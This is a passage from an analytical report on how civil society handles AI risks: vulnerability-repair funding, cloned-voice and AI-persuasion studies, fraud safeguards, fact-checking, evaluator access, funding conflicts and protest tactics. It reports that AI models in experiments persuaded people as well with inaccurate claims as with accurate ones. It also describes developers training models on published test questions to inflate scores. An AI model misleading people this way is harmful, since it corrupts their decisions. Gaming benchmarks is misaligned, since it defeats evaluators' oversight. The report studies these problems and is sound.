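Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic cites the industry's convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Glasswing was only two months old when Schneier wrote. That explains why individual flaws were kept secret, but Anthropic could still publish how long repairs take without helping attackers.

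Anthropic says about 91% of the findings its reviewers had checked were real, so these reports are probably much better than the ones maintainers complain about. But a real flaw takes more work to handle than a false report, because someone has to write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

Several funding programmes are meant to help with this work. The table also draws on Linux Foundation and TNW (2026).

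| Programme | Amount | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits for using Anthropic's models | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Anthropic's gift to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation | $2.5 million | Money | Open-source security |
| Anthropic's gift to the Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Money | Infrastructure, security and community |
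| Linux Foundation grants from AI and cloud companies | $12.5 million | Money | Open-source security |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Repairs, automation and safer software design |

Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund offers up to $135 million in credits, about eight times the $16.5 million it offers in cash. Credits can pay for a model to draft a repair, but not for a maintainer to review it. The projects lack reviewers, so a dollar of cash probably does more good than a dollar of credit. How much the fund helps may depend on whether recipients can get staff time as well as computing.

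A software repair protects a town only after someone installs it. Glasswing would probably not have prevented the Minnesota attacks, because the attackers reached exposed controllers without exploiting conventional software flaws. Taking one modem offline could matter more to a utility like Braham's than hundreds of software repairs.

In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) object that the project's first participants included no AI accountability group and no labour union. They helped found the whistleblower support group Psst and now run Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability, so they are arguing for a larger role for their own field. They welcome Anthropic's decision to warn others, but argue that an attack on this scale would have social and democratic consequences that technology companies are poorly placed to judge.

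Their complaint is weaker as an argument for giving them access to the model. An accountability group with no software to repair would have little use for Mythos Preview, and every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. But Anthropic could have consulted such groups without giving them access. A water workers' union, for example, could have reported which plants still have enough trained staff to run by hand, and told its members to practise doing so before similar models became widely available. In June, Anthropic expected such models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

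## Helping the public resist AI-enabled fraud and persuasion

Fixing software does not protect someone who reads a password to a caller or sends money to a thief. Criminals can now clone a voice cheaply and use AI to write to many victims at once. Public programmes teach people to spot fakes, warn them in advance about manipulation, or change procedures so that people don't have to detect the deception. Trials of teaching and warnings have often found only small benefits, which strengthens the case for changing procedures.

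### How convincing cloned voices are

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A political consultant arranged the call, and a magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs, whose voice cloning cost as little as $5 a month.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. Listeners rarely said yes when the clips came from two different real people with similar voices, so they were not just agreeing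 to everything.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. Longer clips improved their accuracy. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also reports that listeners tended to label clones as human.

The listeners did not know the speakers, and people may be better at recognising a fake of their own daughter's voice. But the second group knew that some voices were artificial, whereas the victim of a frightening call may not consider that the voice could be fake.

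### AI against expert persuaders

Fraudsters also have to persuade their targets. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

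| Human persuaders | Number | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

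Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, so teaching people to check whether a claim sounds true is unlikely to help much.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

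Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This should reassure people worried about elections more than people worried about fraud, because persuasion has to last until polling day to affect a vote but only until the payment goes through for a fraud to succeed.

The experiments did not test fraud. The charity was real, the sums were small, and participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for pay. Many targets of a real scam would hang up or delete the message before a 14-minute argument could begin.

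### Teaching people to spot fakes

Training people to spot fakes works only if the fake contains a sign they can learn and they remember to look for it at the right moment. Cloned voices may already lack such a sign. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people judged whether 297 spoken sentences were human or AI-generated. After listening to about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI", they were barely better at judging 297 new ones.

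Recordings of participants' brain activity did show a stronger response to the difference after training, so longer or better training might eventually help. However, the trial was small, and everyone in it was between 20 and 32. Voice cloning also keeps improving, so the signs people learn to recognize now may be absent from clones made a year later.

Researchers have much more evidence on phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee a fake phishing email about once a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

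In the trial, trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 2% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Each email went to thousands of people, so the trial did not test messages that AI tailors to one person. If AI helps attackers find the lures that work best, the increase in clicks could easily outweigh the 1.7-point benefit of training.

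More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click phishing links later, but they may already have been more careful. The organisation's compulsory yearly course made no clear difference either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

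Other studies disagree about how much training helps. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months of training. But a fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with untrained staff, because the test emails may also have become easier to spot. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the holiday email first and the password email last, clicks would have fallen from about 31% to 2% even without training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed some 14,000 employees for 15 months, and according to Ho and colleagues, those who received training did worse than those who did not. Training may sometimes make people overconfident, a risk that *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) identifies.

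### Making it unnecessary to spot the fake

Even substantially improving each person's judgement may do little to protect an organisation, because an attacker can try everyone. Suppose a thief emails 50 employees, each of whom can change a supplier's bank details, and asks them to redirect a payment. If each has an independent 10% chance of believing the email, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Training that cuts each person's chance to 8.3% lowers the overall chance only to 98.7%. To get the overall chance below 5% through training alone, the company would have to reduce each person's chance to about 0.1%.

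A call-back rule requires employees to ring the supplier on a number already in the company's records before changing any bank details. The rule applies to every request, so it can stop the fraud even when the employee believes the email. The table shows the thief's chance of success at different levels of compliance with the rule.

| How often employees make the call | Untrained staff (10% believe the email) | Trained staff (8.3% believe it) |
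|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 95% of the time | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| 99% of the time | 4.9% | 4.1% |

The compliance rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people who believe the email are as likely to make the call as anyone else. But they may be more likely to skip it, especially if the thief claims to be in a hurry. The call would be harder to skip if software held the payment until a second employee confirmed that the call had been made.

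Training still has some value. It would reduce the average number of deceived employees from five to about four, and people who recognise an attack can warn the others. Having many employees makes a warning more likely. If each of the 50 employees has a 10% chance of reporting the email, the chance that at least one does is again 99.5%, though the report must arrive before a colleague acts on it.

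Families can similarly agree on a password in person and ask for it whenever a caller who claims to be a relative in trouble wants money. This fails if someone forgets the password under stress or has sent it in a message that a scammer can read. Calling the relative back on a known number requires no password, but the relative may not answer, so the family should also choose a second person to call.

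A payment delay can help even someone who ignores both precautions. If a bank holds a large first payment to a new recipient for a day, the customer has time to mention the payment to a friend or reach the relative. The delay also holds up legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat, and a patient thief can coach the victim through the wait.

None of the trials described here tested a call-back rule, a family password or a payment delay. The case for these measures rests on how they work. A bank could test payment delays by randomly assigning customers to different delays and comparing their fraud losses.

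### Warning people about manipulation in advance

Procedures such as calling back to verify a request can protect a bank transfer, but they don't apply to political arguments. To help people resist persuasion, researchers have tried "inoculation", which shows people a weakened example of a manipulation before they meet the real thing. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* explains that inoculation is meant to work in two steps. People first feel a threat that makes them want to resist, then practise on an example that someone has already refuted.

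Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating, false choices and emotional language. They tested the videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. The videos made people better at recognising the techniques, telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content, and deciding what to share. One of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, part of Google, which owns YouTube, so independent tests are particularly useful.

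People recognise a manipulation technique more easily when answering a question than when scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation against emotional manipulation had limited effect in a feed.

Inoculation may also prepare people for the wrong kind of persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than people because it supplied many factual claims, and it used fewer emphatic words than they did. A video about emotional language would not help anyone notice that several of 37 calmly stated claims were false. Slowing the AI down removed its advantage over the coached debaters, so messaging platforms that can identify automated accounts could try limiting how much text those accounts send.

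### How Cofacts checks messages

People who doubt a message can also ask someone else to check it. Cofacts, a volunteer project that began in Taiwan in 2016, lets them submit messages from LINE, the country's main messaging app. Any registered volunteer can write a reply and cite sources, and other users vote on which replies are helpful. The project publishes its code and data, and a Thai non-profit runs its own version.

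*Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compared Cofacts volunteers with two professional fact-checking sites in Taiwan. Among 879 matched cases that the professionals had not already covered, the volunteers answered first in 754. Another 897 cases were excluded because a professional article already existed when someone asked Cofacts. If the professionals are counted as first in those cases, the volunteers were first in only about 42% of all cases. The two groups work well together. When a professional article already existed, volunteers typically replied within 17 minutes, and about half the time they linked directly to one of the two sites.

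To assess accuracy, Zhao and Naaman compared volunteers' and professionals' verdicts on 321 messages that the volunteers had answered first. The two groups agreed on 98.8% of them, but the professionals judged 96.3% of the messages false, so calling every message false would have matched their verdicts almost as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. This is a good result, but it covers only messages that professionals also chose to check.

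Cofacts depends on very few people. By mid-2021 a single account had written about 48% of all replies, and eight others had written another third. Chen reports in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (2026) that about 12 volunteers now handle some 250 new messages a week. Their answers can reach many more people. In one month around 2023, over 500,000 people found the website and more than 57,000 used the LINE chatbot, according to Code for All's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023).

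This works well when thousands of people receive the same scam message, since one reply can answer them all. AI could weaken that advantage by writing a different message to each victim, so volunteers would have more to check and could reuse fewer stored answers. Phone calls are harder to submit, and the caller may have the money before anyone replies.

Even a correct reply changes beliefs only modestly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on volunteer fact-checks on the social network X, cites a review of 30 studies which found that fact-checks shifted political beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who sees a fact-check holds more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who do not.

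### Who is missed, and whether people stop trusting anything

Someone has to doubt a message before submitting it to Cofacts, so the service misses people who are already convinced. According to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, fact-checks on social media often fail to reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation. Chen notes that active Cofacts contributors tend to be comfortable with digital tools and have spare time. Similarly, training shown on phishing pages reaches only people who click. In a typical month at UC San Diego Health, about 90% of employees did not click and so received no training from these pages, though many of them clicked later.

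Programmes for older people fill part of this gap, but their organisers should not assume that younger people can recognise a cloned voice. Barrington and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on how well listeners did so. Family passwords and call-backs also require someone to ring, so a person who lives alone and has no close relatives may need a bank's payment delay or a local volunteer instead.

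Labeling only some false messages can also do harm. *Two Fault Lines* describes an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones look more accurate. A community served by few fact-checkers could therefore come to trust false messages more as labels spread elsewhere.

The opposite danger is that people start to doubt everything. Roozenbeek and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since their videos helped people separate trustworthy from untrustworthy content, which a general rise in suspicion would not have done. But they tested judgements about online content, not whether people still trust their relatives, their bank or the news.

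Telling people to rely on their ears to detect cloned voices on the phone would probably create a lot of needless suspicion. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calls that seem to come from relatives use cloned voices, and that people judge the calls as accurately as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' second test. They would catch six clones and miss four, but also suspect 323 genuine calls. Ringing back after every request for money would take a little time when the call was genuine, but people wouldn't have to decide whether a voice was fake.

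## Where these activities conflict

Campaigners, insiders, testers and community groups often want the same outcome, but an action that helps one of them can hinder another. For example, a leak that helps a campaign may cause an evaluator to lose its access, and people may doubt a watchdog's findings because of a donation that keeps it open.

### Publishing safety tests

A good safety test describes a weakness precisely, and attackers can download it as easily as defenders can. If attackers exploit the weakness faster than defenders repair it, publishing the test does more harm than good. Developers can also train a model on the published questions, which raises its score without making it safer.

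The slow repairs under Project Glasswing and the leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified show that both dangers are real. It is less clear that published safety tools help attackers much. Garak, for example, looks for known problems, which a capable attacker could find without it.

Secrecy also hurts small organisations, which depend on published tools because nobody invites them into private testing groups.

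Suppose 1,000 companies use a chatbot with the same flaw, and 200 of them fix it each month once they know about it. If a tester publishes the flaw immediately, attackers have 3,000 company-months to exploit it (1,000 + 800 + 600 + 400 + 200). If the tester warns the companies privately three months before publishing, only 400 are still exposed at publication, and the total falls to 600 (400 + 200). That benefit disappears if attackers had already found the flaw. Any company that missed the private warning would also start its repairs three months later than if the tester had published immediately.

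| | Full release | Staged release | Private test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the method | Anyone | Chosen testers, then anyone | The owner and any reviewer it admits |
| What attackers learn | Everything at once | Everything after a delay | Little, unless the test leaks |
| Training to the test | Easy | Easy after publication | Difficult |
| Best use | Everyday errors, such as wrong legal deadlines | Security flaws that someone can repair | Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon |

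Testers can also divide their questions at random, publish half and keep the rest private. If a model gets 90% of 300 published questions right but only 80% of 300 private ones, the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the developer trained on the published half, deliberately or not. With only 50 questions in each half, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

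A staged release needs a fixed publication date, or the delay may become permanent. Small organisations are likely to suffer most if testers publish too early or too little. They are often the last to repair a published flaw, and without enough published findings they have to rely on the developer's claims about what they buy.

### Access and independence

An evaluator that depends on a company's permission for access may soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. A watchdog that refuses access avoids this pressure but has to rely largely on what the company discloses.

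That reliance can lead to serious mistakes, as when the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using evidence from shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Softened criticism is harder to detect, because outsiders do not see what an evaluator left out.

The best evidence that criticism need not end access is that Anthropic gave METR much wider access five months after METR had criticised one of its risk reports. But Anthropic had by then publicly promised to admit evaluators, so refusing its best-known critic would have been embarrassing. After METR helped to expose the break-in, OpenAI agreed to a narrower project than METR had proposed. This could have been a penalty for criticism, but concerns about security or cost could also explain it.

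Groups with and without access could divide the work. Watchdogs could send questions to an evaluator, which would publish the answers and list any questions the company had prevented it from investigating. The evaluator's contract could also set a minimum duration, so that the company couldn't end the work after a harsh interim finding.

If an evaluator is too lenient, outsiders who never agreed to the risk may be harmed, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's test went wrong. A false alarm from a watchdog without access causes a delay that harms the company and its customers, and people may ignore the watchdog's next warning.

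### Leaks and openness

Employees can disagree with their company in public without revealing secrets. After someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. Some of the company's technical staff publicly disagreed, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. Employees can also show dissent through political donations. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, report that OpenAI's workers aligned with its competitor. Neither kind of dissent gives a company a good reason to hide test results from its staff.

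A leak gives a company a reason to show test results to fewer employees, but doing so makes it more likely that everyone misses a danger. Suppose five employees see a worrying test result, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising what it means. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If only two see it, the chance falls to 51%.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak investigation. This shows how strongly a company may react to a leak, but it does not show that leaks reduced access to safety information. Testing that would require comparing how many employees could see test results before and after a leak, and accounting for companies' other reasons for secrecy.

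Companies may also monitor outsiders. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports on one such project. After the attack on Altman's home, AI companies have good reason to look for threats of violence. But a system that also recorded lawful campaigning could discourage employees from talking to campaigners.

Leaks have exposed things that companies would not have disclosed voluntarily, such as OpenAI's exit agreements. Companies can reduce the need for leaks by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators. They could also guarantee that safety staff keep their access to test results during a leak investigation, and report any restriction on that access to an outside evaluator.

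An insider who leaks the wrong information may lose her career, and an attacker may exploit what she revealed. If she stays silent about a real danger, the people it harms may never learn that anyone knew about it.

### Preparedness and prevention

Community preparedness can reduce the harm from dangerous models, but a company might use that preparedness to justify releasing more of them. If preparedness cuts the harm from each release by 30%, total harm still rises when the number of equally dangerous releases grows by more than 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

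Some of the people building AI also pay to soften its effects. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes how OpenResearch, a non-profit lab that Altman helped found, ran a $60 million study of cash payments. Altman contributed $14 million. For three years, about a third of the 3,000 lower-income participants received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The larger payments gave people more freedom in decisions about work and housing, but did not solve problems such as chronic illness or unaffordable homes.

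In April Altman said he no longer believed in a universal basic income as strongly as he once had, and he has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead. The study is useful whatever his motives, but his change of mind shows that a developer's preferred remedy is a poor basis for accepting a risk, because the developer can abandon the remedy once the technology is in use.

None of this shows that preparedness has led a company to release a model sooner. A board paper that cited public preparedness as a reason for release would be much better evidence. Project Glasswing shows that a company can instead give defenders a head start.

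Communities also need to prepare no matter what the leading companies decide, because open-weight models are only months behind those companies' best models and some attackers may not need AI at all.

One way to reduce the conflict is to let developers take credit only for defences that already work. A company that claimed utilities were ready for a new model would have to show how many had taken their controllers off the internet, rather than how many it had offered to train. Someone other than the developer would check the figures.

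Companies could use a town's preparations to justify riskier releases, which would expose it to more attacks. But if prevention fails and campaigners have neglected preparedness, the town would face attacks without a plan.

### Money and the charge of capture

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who have a financial interest in AI companies.

| Source | Where the money comes from | What it supports | Possible bias |
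|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook and other investments, including Anthropic | Coefficient Giving, which funds safety research and journalism | Towards Anthropic |
| Anthropic, its founders and staff | Anthropic shares | Policy advocacy, elections and promised gifts to charity | Towards rules that suit Anthropic |
| OpenAI's non-profit | About 26% of OpenAI | Its own charitable work | Towards OpenAI |
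| Leading the Future's donors | Venture capital and OpenAI | Candidates who favour light regulation | Towards light rules |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | Sales of chips and software | The testing tools garak and PyRIT | Towards tests that suit their products |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Earlier that year, he and his wife, Tuna, had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. They will not profit personally, but their charities can still do more if Anthropic grows. They gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 but own no stake in the company.

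Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims in a social media post that the stake is now worth more than $7.7 billion and makes up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. He argues that METR depends on this money and so cannot risk harming Anthropic. He adds that the same money pays for journalism about AI's dangers through the Tarbell Center. He concludes that as Anthropic's value rises, the organisations that evaluate AI grow, and so does alarm about AI, regardless of the actual danger.

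His figures do not fit well with earlier ones. Forbes India valued Good Ventures at about $10 billion. If its other assets have not changed, a stake of $7.7 billion would be about 44% of the foundation, or about 27% of the foundation and Moskovitz's $11 billion personal fortune combined. The foundation would then depend heavily on Anthropic, but the company's failure would not end the couple's giving.

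METR publicly criticised an Anthropic report, which also counts against Bass. Redwood Research is a harder case for his theory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, so a bias towards Anthropic would have made its findings too harsh rather than too soft. Readers therefore have reason to check both evaluators' work for unfairness to OpenAI as well as leniency towards Anthropic.

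The dependence may soon grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, though Stan notes that this is a projection. If an accident made AI shares fall, groups that investigate accidents could lose funding when their work was most needed.

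Safety campaigners accuse the industry of buying weak rules, but some of their own money is hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, a non-profit, had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. Anthropic barred the use of its $20 million gift to influence federal elections, but this has limited effect because the gift can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for elections. Two groups closer to the industry or the Trump administration also hid their donors, though they had not passed money to super PACs at that point. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication's criticism of a safety group is some evidence of editorial independence.

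Funders also influence the field by choosing which groups survive. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he had too little time to investigate every promising application seriously when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants. Advisers in that position may favour people they already know. Philea's *From the sidelines to the frontlines* (2025) argues that grassroots activists lack the money and training to respond to AI. Its writers work for CANVAS, which trains such activists, so they have an interest in the remedy they propose.

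A pooled fund could reduce these problems by selling donated AI shares immediately, spreading its grants over several years, and limiting how much of a group's budget comes from any one donor. Uncorrected capture would leave the public relying on biased assessments, but false accusations of capture could drive donors away. Small groups would then be likely to close first, leaving companies to investigate themselves.

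### Present harms and catastrophe

Legislators and journalists have limited time, so groups that work on discrimination or surveillance worry that talk of human extinction will draw attention away from their issues. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review urges funders to support groups with a rights-based approach, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The research group Social Change Lab makes nearly the opposite complaint in Waging Nonviolence (2025), arguing that campaigns over cases such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system misidentified, remain local and do not address larger risks.

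Public opinion does not seem to force a choice between these activities. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulation in seven countries, and respondents preferred safety to innovation in all three application areas it tested. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and describe AI as not yet strongly polarising.

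The two sides have also worked together. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and child-safety groups, unions and catastrophic-risk groups all opposed the federal moratorium. A group coordinating protests against data centres supported a London march that included PauseAI, which wants to pause advanced AI development, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

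Such alliances are easiest to break when a legislator offers only some members what they want, as in the proposed compromise on the moratorium. Partners could agree in advance to refuse that kind of deal. They could also campaign for clauses that serve both sides, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

If civil society groups focus only on preventing catastrophe, people already facing wrongful arrest or fabricated sexual images lose the most. Focusing only on present harms would leave everyone at risk of a disaster that nobody tried to prevent.

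### Disruptive protest and moderate groups

A radical flank is a group with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest of its movement. It might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments. Participants read about a campaign group that used either radical or moderate tactics, then about a second, moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, pouring blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) used fictional news reports about peaceful and violent environmental groups. In *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens,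 2025), Germans read about a climate protest that either took place in a park or blocked a road.

Two other studies used different methods. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) analysed press coverage and surveys about the British group, which is known for disrupting traffic and sport. Social Change Lab asked academics who study protest for their opinions.

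| Research | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights and climate | 2,772 people | Radical tactics raised support for moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on one scale and from 69.3 to 73.2 on another |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485 people in Britain, 455 in the US | Moderates gained support in the first experiment; radicals lost it in the second |
| Joly and colleagues | About 1,700 people | Respondents disliked the blockade, but support for the protesters' demands did not change significantly |
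| Berglund and colleagues | Press articles and several surveys | 16% viewed Just Stop Oil favourably; no lasting shift in opinion on climate or oil licences |
| Social Change Lab | 120 academics | 69% thought disruption could help well-known, popular causes; for little-known, unpopular ones, 48% thought it effective and 42% ineffective |

The gains for moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments are small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each. If support follows a bell curve, the average person who read about radical tactics supported the moderates more strongly than about 56% of those who did not. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. The moderates' gains came from radical tactics rather than radical demands. Participants read about the two groups one after the other,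 which makes them more likely to contrast the groups than they would be in ordinary life.

Evidence from real protests is less certain. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% after a Just Stop Oil campaign, according to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*. But *Protest movements* criticises such before-and-after surveys because people may give the answers they think researchers want.

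Disliking protesters does not necessarily turn people against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but increased concern about climate change. In Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, disruptive protests harmed attitudes towards the cause in the short term, though the group's other research suggests this fades. Joly and colleagues found no significant change, but their evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests because they recruited volunteers online. Participants who read about the peaceful protest rated the activists' actions 8 out of 11 on average, so many were probably sympathetic already.

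Just Stop Oil also shows that a campaign can become well known without its demand being widely understood. In a small survey by Berglund and colleagues, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could state its demand reasonably accurately. Politicians used its protests to justify tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to four or five years in prison.

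AI protesters face a similar problem. A hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind earned press coverage but no response from either company, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). *Go mobilize*, which compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, also finds that small protests can attract a lot of coverage. It identifies the AI protests' main weakness as a lack of political allies, though this is less true now that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning uncontrollable AI.

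On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Duffy (2026) reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the accused had posted in PauseAI's open chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not a formal member. According to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, a second group, Stop AI, had told him that he would be banned for discussing violence, and he did not return. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, nevertheless blamed the rhetoric of both movements.

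Simpson and colleagues warned that opponents could cancel the benefit moderates get from the contrast with radicals by linking the two. The risk is probably greater in AI, because the contrast helps moderates only if the public can tell the groups apart, and AI campaign groups are much less familiar than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Opinion about AI is also newer and less divided than opinion about climate change, so protest could move it further in either direction.

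Most of the research measures public support, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains that AI safety groups have traditionally worked through officials and company staff. A protest could make a moderate group more popular but lose it meetings with the people it needs to persuade. The research therefore weakly supports peaceful disruption aimed at AI companies and does not support violence. Respondents to the survey of academics thought protests worked better when they directly targeted the institutions causing harm.

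Moderate groups can protect themselves without condemning every peaceful protest. They can publish rules against violence, enforce them in their online forums and state their own demands separately. If disruption backfires, activists may go to prison and moderate groups may lose influence they spent years building. But the public remains exposed to dangers that more pressure might have reduced if campaigners avoid disruption when it would have worked.
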